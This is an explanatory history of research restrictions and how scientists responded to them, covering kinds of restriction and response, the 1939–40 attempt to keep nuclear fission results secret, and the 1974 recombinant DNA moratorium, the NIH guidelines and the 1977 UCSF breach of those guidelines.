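# How Researchers Have Responded to Restrictions on Their Work

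## Kinds of research restriction and kinds of response

A research restriction is any rule or agreement that stops, delays, licenses or conditions research or its publication. Governments impose many of them, but funders, journals and scientists have also written their own. The modern history starts in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues not to publish results on nuclear fission. Later restrictions have covered genetic engineering, cryptography, embryo research, work on dangerous viruses and, most recently, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the research that produces them. Scientists and engineers have obeyed restrictions, argued with them, sued over them, moved to where they did not apply and, in a few cases, broken them in secret. Whether continuing the work breaks a restriction, and what the researcher risks by continuing,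 depend on the restriction's legal form.

### Kinds of restriction

A voluntary moratorium is a pause that researchers agree on among themselves. It binds only those who accept it, and only colleagues enforce it, so a scientist who breaks it risks little beyond their good opinion. The best-known example dates from July 1974, when a committee of molecular biologists asked their field to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) until someone had assessed the hazards. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, describe moratoria partly as a way for scientists to reassure the public that they deserve its money and trust, which also helps to keep outside regulators away.

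Politicians also use the word "moratorium" for rules that scientists never agreed to and that nobody intends to lift. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US commission then considering what to do about human cloning, Cook-Deegan distinguishes a suspension pending further analysis from "a ban I don't want to call a ban". The 1974 pause was a true suspension, since written safety guidelines replaced it. By contrast, in 1985 Congress suspended most funding for research on living fetuses until a new congressional bioethics committee had reported. The committee lost its budget in 1989 without reporting on anything, and the suspension stayed in place until 1993. A fair way to tell a suspension from a ban is to check whether the rule names the event that will end it and whether anybody is working to bring that event about.

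A funding condition applies only to work paid for by a given funder and leaves other work legal. One example is the current US rule on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed kind makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. The policy, issued in July 2026, bars federal money for experiments that carry a substantial risk of, for instance, helping a pathogen spread or resist treatment, where the outcome could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). It applies to every scientist who holds or applies for federal life-science money and every institution that receives such money, and the funding agencies enforce it. A violator can lose current grants immediately and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years, and the government may treat a scientist's violation as the employer's too. According to a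 footnote in the policy, stopping all such research, including the privately funded part, would take a new statute.

Funders can also impose smaller penalties. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, can withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, or suspend or terminate a grant, according to NIH's *Remedies for Noncompliance or Enforcement Actions*. The sums are sometimes modest. In 1980, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission. The government withheld $162,283 as a result, according to a 1982 record from the health department's grant appeals board (GAB), but the damage to his career was much greater.

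A licensing rule forbids everyone in a country from carrying out an activity without an authority's permission, whoever funds it. Britain regulates embryo research this way. An export control is a licensing rule that covers sending listed goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Commerce and State Departments issue most of the licences, and a wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under US rules, a conversation in front of a foreign national can count as a "deemed export", even if nothing leaves the country. American Scientist's *How Much Free Speech for Scientists?* (2000) argues that officials had defined this so poorly that the rules discouraged many scientists from attending foreign conferences or making foreign contacts. The article is a polemic and offers no figures, but the mechanism is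 plausible, since scientists who are unsure what is forbidden will tend to avoid some things that are allowed.

A secrecy order forbids a particular person to disclose a particular piece of work. The main American version operates through the patent office. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a defence agency that considers disclosing an invention dangerous to national security can have the Commissioner of Patents order the inventor to keep it secret, even when the government has no stake in it. The order lasts a year, and the commissioner can renew it repeatedly. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may claim compensation. An inventor who discloses the invention can forfeit the patent application and any claim against the government, and a separate section adds a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

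The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives a total of 6,471 invention secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The government issued 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in fiscal 2020. Some apply to private inventors who have never worked for the government. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 43 such orders among the 85 new ones in fiscal 2018 and called the category constitutionally suspect because the government is restraining a private citizen's speech in advance.

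Prepublication review, in which researchers show a paper to an authority before publishing it, can be voluntary or mandatory. A weapons scientist with a security clearance accepts review as part of the job and can be fired or prosecuted for skipping it. An academic who sends papers to an agency as a courtesy can stop at any time without penalty.

A criminal ban applies to everyone in a country. Police and prosecutors enforce it, and violators can go to prison. In Germany it is a crime to make genetic changes to human germ cells, the cells that pass genes to the next generation. When Cook-Deegan was writing, the British authority had no power to license such changes, while in the United States NIH's recombinant DNA committee said only that it would not "at present" entertain proposals. The American wording left officials free to change their position, whereas Germany would have needed an act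 of parliament to do so.

The wording of a rule matters as much as its type. In 1995 Donald Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a way to keep mothers from passing on a disease through their mitochondria, cell structures that carry a few genes of their own. A doctor would move the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor egg whose nucleus had been removed, then fertilise that egg. As Cook-Deegan read the laws of the time, this was very likely a crime in Germany and apparently could not be licensed in Britain. Yet it did not require review by the American committee, because it involved no DNA splicing.

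### Kinds of response

Researchers who meet a restriction have seven broad courses open to them.

| Response | What the researcher does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance | Obeys the rule | Biologists held off the experiments named in the 1974 moratorium; Cook-Deegan knew of no breach |
| Compliance under protest | Obeys the rule while publicly disputing it | Charles Thomas of Harvard called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary" and kept to the guidelines |
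| Legal challenge | Asks a court to strike down or narrow the rule | Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued the US government in 1995 over the licence it required for publishing encryption code |
| Reclassification | Argues that the work falls outside the rule's definitions, and continues on that basis | Supporters of stem cell research argued in 1999 that cells taken from embryos are not embryos, so a ban on funding embryo research did not cover them |
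| Relocation | Moves the work to a country, funder or institution that the rule does not reach | American research on in vitro fertilisation went to private clinics when federal money was unavailable |
| Evasion | Breaks or circumvents the rule and hides the fact | Cline treated his two patients abroad without the approvals he needed at home |
| Open defiance | Breaks the rule, or announces the intention to, in public | Opponents of US export law in the 1990s wore T-shirts printed with encryption code and a warning that the shirt was a munition |

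Much of the disagreement about whether scientists respect restrictions comes from people drawing these distinctions differently. A scientist who turns to private money when the government stops funding embryo research has broken no rule. Cook-Deegan points out that members of Congress who voted for the American funding bans knew the same research would continue in the private sector. The switch to private money is therefore not evidence that bans fail or that scientists are lawless. In 1988, however, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment observed that the funding ban had removed federal officials' most direct means of influencing how embryo research and infertility treatment developed.

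Private funding does not always free researchers from federal restrictions. The rules in NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH support for it, including projects that NIH does not fund. If one laboratory ignores the rules, NIH can suspend grants elsewhere in the institution or require prior approval for all of the institution's recombinant projects. A biologist at a large university who wants to escape these conditions therefore has to leave the university as well as give up the grant. Earlier gain-of-function policies did not cover research without federal funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Under the 2026 policy, institutions with federal life-science money must report privately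 funded gain-of-function work every year. Institutions without such money are only urged to follow the federal oversight procedures, though the policy implies that refusing may count against them if they apply for funds later.

The hardest distinction to make is between reclassification and evasion, and people on each side of a dispute tend to make it in whatever way suits them. When the White House paused gain-of-function funding in May 2025, it said that researchers had used "subjective interpretation of policies" to evade oversight, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The researchers would presumably have said they were applying the policies' definitions. As the terms are used here, evasion involves concealment and reclassification does not. A scientist who tells the funder "I think this experiment falls outside your rule, and here is why"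 has reclassified the work, even if the argument is bad. One who reaches the same conclusion privately and leaves inconvenient details out of the application is close to evasion.

To make that judgement explicit, the 2026 policy requires the scientist who leads a project to state in writing whether the project meets the definition. The new federal review board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and a deliberately false "no" is itself a violation. But the definition still depends on whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and two honest virologists could disagree about that.

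Protest causes the opposite confusion, because people easily mistake a loud critic for a violator. Thomas sat on the committee that drafted the recombinant DNA guidelines and said openly that he thought the dangers were exaggerated. When an environmental group found that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, the story reached the newspapers and then the Senate, and his recombinant DNA grants stopped for five months. Investigators at Harvard and NIH concluded that his laboratory had followed the guidelines throughout.

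### What the record misses

Thomas came under suspicion because someone asked for the files. People other than the enforcers often discover violations. In early 1977 two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned genes with a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory's directors did not mention this when they announced the results in May. A reporter at the journal *Science* made it public in September, and further facts emerged only in the 1990s, when a patent lawsuit gave the other side's lawyers access to laboratory records. Those facts might never have come out if the gene had been worth less money. Cook-Deegan describes the breaches of the recombinant DNA guidelines as "the two times we know about." Any such count is a minimum, and it makes researchers look more obedient than they were.

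Fame has the opposite effect. People remember Cline because he broke a rule, but pay little attention to the physicians who followed the same rule and waited. Matthijs Maas makes a similar point about technology in general in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), arguing that people remember failures of arms control better than weapons that nobody built. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned the majority. Maas regards the list of abandoned technologies as a low estimate, since it includes only those that left public documents.

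Experiments that nobody attempted are even harder to count. Kempner and colleagues, who interviewed 41 academic researchers in 2002 and 2003, note that social scientists have more trouble measuring absences than occurrences. They therefore asked the researchers what they had decided not to do. The constraint the researchers mentioned most often was the expectation of getting into trouble, which leaves no archival record.

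In 2003 members of Congress attacked a set of NIH grants, most of them for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. NIH defended every grant and withdrew none, and no rule changed. Kempner (2008) surveyed the scientists involved for *The Chilling Effect*, and 82 of them replied, about half. Of these, 51 per cent said they now removed provocative words from their applications. One wrote: "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 17 per cent had dropped studies or let them lapse, 7 per cent had redesigned studies to look less sensitive, and one scientist had left the country. Scientists who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages could be too high for the whole group. Even so, dozens of scientists had changed their research or how they described it, and official records of compliance or violations would not include these changes.

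Hidden breaches and unrecorded restraint distort the record in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so the historical cases cannot give a rate of compliance. They can show which responses occurred, under what sort of rule, and what happened to the people involved. Each of the nine cases below, from the fission secrecy campaign of 1939 to the restrictions on AI companies in the 2020s, has a documented rule or request and a documented response from identifiable people. That requirement favours disputes that reached a court, a hearing or a newspaper. It also favours the United States, where lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests have opened files that other countries keep closed.

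## The attempt to keep nuclear fission results secret, 1939–1940

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei can split when struck by neutrons, which nuclei do not repel because they have no electric charge. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy, but a laboratory uses far more energy producing the neutrons, most of which miss. The practical question in early 1939 was therefore whether a splitting nucleus gives off neutrons of its own, and how many. Some of these neutrons will escape, and other nuclei will absorb some without splitting. If each fission still causes more than one further fission on average, the number grows at every step and a chain reaction follows. If each causes two, for example, one fission becomes about a thousand after ten steps. If the average is below one, the process dies out. Physicists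 could therefore use the neutron count to judge whether uranium might yield a power source or a bomb.

### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, British physicists responded coolly and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

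After news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to urge secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there. Szilard recalls in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi why, he put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, and Rabi replied that this was not remote if people might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

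On 2 February Szilard wrote a tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was likely to look for the neutrons. He mentioned bombs and the danger of their falling into the hands of "certain governments", but said he was writing only to explain a cable that he might send later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski detected the neutrons and reported them in the journal *Nature* in mid-March.

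Two teams at Columbia, one of them Szilard's, had meanwhile found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he said this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. Columbia asked the journal to delay publication.

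Then they heard about the French note. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that the French had reported only that fission releases neutrons, not yet how many. He also expected the French to agree to secrecy eventually, since the Americans could read French results but the French could not read theirs. Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

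While Pegram hesitated, Szilard and his friends gathered support for the pact. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Halban's, cabled the terms to Paris. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. In the meantime, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed, as did John Tate, editor of *Physical Review*, which handled nearly every important American physics paper. Weart judges that the scheme mainly still lacked the consent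 of the French.

### The answer from Paris

Joliot-Curie cabled on about 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had reported the Carnegie group's neutrons in February. Szilard replied that those were harmless delayed neutrons, emitted seconds after fission, and that the Carnegie group had now promised to cooperate. Joliot-Curie answered that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish.

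The refusal rested partly on a mistaken report by Science Service, an American news agency, which had described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie one, although the two groups had observed different things. Weart thinks the French had very likely seen the report. If so, they would have believed that the important facts were already leaking out in America and that somebody else was getting the credit.

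In a letter to Szilard dated 19 April, Joliot-Curie gave what he said were his only reasons. Laboratories that Szilard had not contacted were also working on the question, and journals and newspapers in several countries had already explained what fission might do. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided it covered every laboratory likely to take up the subject.

Decades later, members of the group recalled more reasons for not joining the pact. If they kept quiet, a rival might publish first, and they might then struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees loosely attached to Columbia were promoting. Joliot-Curie also believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. The group expected private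 copies of papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* had published because its authors sent it in before all the Americans had joined. This may be a garbled version of the Carnegie episode. Joliot-Curie's own letter is the best evidence of what he was willing to say in 1939, but he was writing to a colleague he had just turned down and had good reason not to mention rivalry. The later recollections do mention it, and they are more believable on that point because the motive does the group no particular credit. Doubt that everyone would stay silent appears in both the letter and the recollections.

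Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish. According to Szilard, one reason was a misunderstanding. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. But Goldhaber had learned of them from Szilard and had promised to say nothing. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April. A week later *Nature* published a second French note, which estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. Columbia's estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look barely possible, but the French estimate convinced many physicists that it was a real prospect.

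Several governments heard about the fission results within days. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens recount in *Nuclear Fission* (1986) that two Hamburg chemists wrote to the German War Office on 24 April to suggest that fission could be used to make an explosive. On 29 April a conference under the education ministry decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. In Britain a minister was already asking colleagues to obtain Belgian uranium. When war broke out in September, Germany was the only world power with a military office devoted solely to fission.

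Scholars disagree about whether silence would have prevented much of this. Weart believes that the campaign came "within an inch of success" and notes that only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this kind of experiment. Badash and colleagues stress that scientists often make the same discovery independently, so one group can rarely suppress an idea. Fission itself was public, and German physicists were capable of counting neutrons. A complete pact would probably have gained months, which mattered at the time. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises a 2015 study by Grace, who concluded that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best but that his efforts probably helped to bring about the censorship that followed.

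### The Breit committee

Once the war began, French, British and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, continued. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably sustain a chain reaction, and he asked the journal not to print it yet. To press the government to act, he prompted Albert Einstein to write a letter warning that the paper would appear unless somebody delayed it. An intermediary passed the letter to President Roosevelt, but the government still declined to censor anyone. At a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

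Szilard went on persuading authors one at a time to withhold their results. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, held back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which determines whether a graphite reactor can work. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had decided in favor of publication a year earlier, now asked for secrecy, and Fermi complied. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element capable of fission, later named plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

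Szilard told the chairman of the government's uranium committee that a physicist without a reputation was making a real sacrifice by not publishing, and proposed a fund to supplement such physicists' salaries. The committee remained almost inactive.

Persuasion also failed to reach authors who did not realise that their work mattered. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step towards making Turner's new element, but they had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested against its publication.

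Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun work on a more systematic arrangement. He belonged to a division of the National Research Council, where he proposed a committee to control publication. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. In AIP's *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled that some people at the meeting were sceptical and that one of them later admitted to having been wrong. The subcommittee he chaired officially dealt with isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium. He left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against Szilard.

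When an editor was unsure whether to publish a paper on uranium, the editor sent it to Breit, who usually mailed copies to the subcommittee's members and then reported their verdict. The subcommittee let harmless papers through and restricted sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Within a year 237 journals were cooperating, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*, and the parent committee covered every field related to defence. No law required this prepublication review, and Smyth congratulated American scientists on their "complete cooperation". That praise means less for the later years, because most physicists soon joined war projects and had few papers left to submit.

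The war had changed some minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The war had also stopped the Paris group, the main competitors, from publishing, so an American who kept quiet ran much less risk of reading the same result in *Nature* a month later. An American arrangement could therefore work without French agreement, which had been impossible in the spring of 1939.

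The second change was central review. Szilard's plan had required each laboratory to trust all the others to withhold their results. Breit's plan let journal editors hold papers back, and a committee could spot a dangerous paper even when its authors had not.

Before the committee existed, Weisskopf's cable had already proposed sending papers to journals as usual to record priority. Breit, as chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee, made a more generous offer. He expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

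The journal kept the main part of that promise. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues had submitted a paper on the element now called plutonium in January 1941 and a second paper confirming the discovery in March. Both were published in April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces the letters in which Tate, still the editor, prepared to release 18 withheld items. He consulted the authors, who favoured publication. A former head of the Manhattan Project's declassification committee advised him that an article belonged to its author and that the editor had no legal duty to consult anybody, though it would be prudent to do so. The five-year delay did not deprive Seaborg and McMillan of credit for the work, for which they shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

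### What German and Soviet physicists inferred

The withheld carbon measurement may have been the most valuable secret of the committee era. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. For that to happen, German physicists would have had to trust the American figure over their own, or at least repeat the experiment.

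Weart mentions no German who deduced a bomb project from the American silence, but Americans did draw conclusions from Germany's silence. In April 1940 Szilard drafted new letters to Joliot-Curie, citing reports that Germany was preventing publication on uranium and asking whether the French had changed their policy.

Soviet physicists learned much from others' publications. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, wrote a paper on calculating a critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction. He hesitated to publish it but went ahead because a chain reaction in ordinary uranium seemed so unlikely. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in an Atomic Heritage Foundation interview (*David Holloway’s Interview*, 2018) that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton relied on this paper. By 1941 they had calculated that a bomb would need about 10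 kilograms of uranium, but the German invasion prevented them from publishing the result.

People noticed the later silence. TIME reported on the "voluntary censorship" of American science and noted that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's anniversary article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov was right, but the Soviet government already had better evidence. According to Holloway, a spy had delivered a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in October 1941. Soviet officials did nothing with it at first, and the head of the secret police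 suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942 after receiving information about German work.

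## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 moratorium and the NIH guidelines

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues not to do certain experiments, whereas Szilard had asked physicists to continue their experiments but keep the results to themselves.

To make the recombinant DNA used in these experiments, a biologist usually starts with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy separately from their chromosome. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA at one particular sequence of six letters and leaves short single strands at the cut ends. These strands match at every cut, so a cut plasmid will stick to a cut fragment from a frog or a virus, and another enzyme seals the join. The biologist mixes the new ring with bacteria soaked in calcium, and a few of them take it up. If the plasmid carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, that antibiotic will kill the bacteria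 without the ring. Each surviving colony contains a huge number of copies of one foreign fragment. Biologists call this cloning the fragment, and call the plasmid a vector.

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Biologists feared that a strain carrying a cancer gene from a virus, a toxin gene or a new antibiotic resistance might infect a laboratory worker and spread. They knew of no such case and had no good way to estimate how likely one was.

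### From one abandoned experiment to a general pause

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a new graduate student, joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. She planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, into a plasmid and clone them in *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that when she described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971, one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, told her to stop and contacted Berg to say the same. Mertz told Berg she would not continue. Berg saw no real danger at first, but after taking advice he suspended the work that winter. His laboratory had by then joined SV40 to a plasmid in a test tube, but nobody there put the product into a living cell.

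Mertz moved to other work on SV40. In 1972 she was one of several researchers who discovered the matching ends that EcoRI leaves, which made recombinant DNA easy to produce. She used them to join SV40 to a plasmid again. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put the result into *E. coli*, she said she had destroyed it in a steriliser because of the hazard.

The Stanford laboratory lost ground because of its restraint. In early 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned bacterial genes, and later that year they and another of Berg's students cloned frog DNA. Yi argues that the suspension in Berg's laboratory gave them the chance to do this first. Mertz might not have succeeded first even if she had continued, because, as Cohen (2013) points out in *DNA cloning*, the Berg group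 had inserted the virus into a gene that the plasmid needs to copy itself. Nobody knew that when she gave up the experiment.

Boyer described the first cloning results in June 1973 at a Gordon Research Conference. One listener said, "now we can put together any DNAs we want to". The next morning the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote a letter asking it to set up a committee on the hazards. *Science* printed the letter in September, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the committee.

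Meanwhile laboratories were writing to Cohen for his plasmid. Some planned the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, and Berg told a reporter for Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked". His committee met in April 1974. In a letter published on 26 July, it asked scientists throughout the world to defer experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not naturally have, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. The committee did not ask anyone to stop cloning ordinary animal DNA, but said that nobody should undertake it lightly. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter. The committee also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international conference.

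Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", and Cook-Deegan likewise found no known breach. Nobody inspected laboratories, so breaches could have gone unnoticed. Full compliance is still believable, because the pause lasted only seven months, did not cover most cloning experiments, and was due to be ended or replaced at a scheduled conference. Berg was also asking others to forgo an experiment that he had already forgone.

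Stanford applied for a patent on the basic cloning method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Cohen had filed an invention disclosure with the university a month before the letter appeared. A Stanford official noted that it was awkward to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". According to Yi, Berg worried that publicity about the patent might derail the safety discussions. Cohen later defended the patent partly on safety grounds, since Stanford could require companies that took a licence to follow the NIH guidelines.

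### Asilomar and the guidelines

The conference opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and 16 reporters who had agreed to file nothing until it was over. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, ruled out two subjects: the genetic engineering of human beings and the military uses of gene splicing. After three and a half days the participants agreed that most experiments could go ahead if safeguards matched the estimated hazard, and that a few should wait. On the day the conference ended, an NIH advisory committee met and adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research.

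The final guidelines took another sixteen months, partly because the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He also knew that publishing the guidelines before an environmental impact statement might expose NIH to a charge of breaking federal environmental law. He published them anyway on 23 June 1976, and the final impact statement followed in October 1977.

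Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains how the rules worked. They put off six kinds of experiment altogether, including cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, cloning genes for powerful toxins and releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. Every other experiment needed two sorts of containment:

- Physical containment ran from P1, which meant ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed and isolated facility of which very few existed. P3 required safety cabinets and lower air pressure than in the rest of the building.
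- Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and measured how badly the bacterium and its vector would fare outside the laboratory. EK1 covered the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in a human gut. An EK2 combination had further crippling mutations and had passed laboratory tests, while EK3 also required tests in animals or people.

The required levels rose as the source of the DNA came closer to humans. For example, cloning a random mixture of plant fragments required P2 and EK1, and cloning a mixture from a rat required P3 and EK2. For DNA from humans and other primates, scientists needed P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system, so in practice they had to work in a P4 laboratory. Scientists could use an EK2 or EK3 system only after the NIH director had certified it on the advisory committee's recommendation.

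The principal investigator was mainly responsible for assessing hazards, training staff and reporting accidents. Each institution had to set up a biohazard committee to check that its facilities met the standard. According to Fredrickson, the scientists who wrote the rules did not want these committees second-guessing their experiments and preferred to have NIH interpret the rules. As a result, a small office in Bethesda, by its own admission desperately understaffed, had to answer questions from laboratories across the country.

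Compliance with the guidelines was a condition of funding. They applied to NIH's own laboratories, its contractors and its grantees, and by January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other agencies had applied them to their grantees too. They did not bind companies spending their own money. Singer expected private laboratories to comply voluntarily, and Cook-Deegan reports that they did.

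Private-sector scientists had practical as well as ethical reasons to comply. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties, and a scandal in a company laboratory would have helped them pass. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to Bethesda to read passages from the proposed laws. Fredrickson says the scientists soon lost their indifference.

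Some researchers complied by redesigning their experiments or moving them. Boyer, who co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, wanted bacteria that could make human insulin for people with diabetes. Cloning the natural human gene would have meant working at P4, so Genentech paid chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build an artificial insulin gene. The guidelines did not apply to this in the same way, because they were aimed mainly at the unknown genes that might come along with natural animal DNA. One of the City of Hope scientists later confirmed that the recombinant DNA controversy had influenced the change of plan. Genentech's scientists had bacteria making human insulin in 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with them. The guidelines also led Walter Gilbert's rival team, which had been working at Harvard, to move its insulin cloning to a P4 laboratory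 in Britain.

### The UCSF breach, January to November 1977

A third competitor in the insulin race, a team at UCSF, broke the guidelines seven months after they were issued. The only other known violation was Martin Cline's experiments on patients in 1980.

At the start of 1977 NIH had certified two plasmids for work with mammalian DNA. The UCSF scientists preferred a newer one, pBR322, which members of Boyer's laboratory had designed and which made cloning much simpler. The NIH advisory committee met from 15 to 17 January and approved pBR322 provisionally, pending more safety data, but the director still had to certify it before anyone could use it. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague there phoned Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich told William Rutter, the head of the department, that he had heard the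 plasmid was approved and that he planned to use it. Rutter agreed without checking. Another postdoctoral researcher, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

On 4 February Ullrich and others learned at a meeting that NIH had not certified pBR322. They made no new clones after that but kept growing and analysing the ones they had. UCSF's biosafety committee later reported that there was "no satisfactory explanation" for this. On 1 March Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory where Ullrich worked, heard the same thing about pBR322 from an NIH official at a conference in Utah. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had cloned the rat insulin gene, the first gene cloned from a mammal.

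Goodman soon began to look for a commercial partner. He called Eli Lilly on 9 March and met people from Genentech on 12 March. His notes from a call to Genentech on 15 March read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

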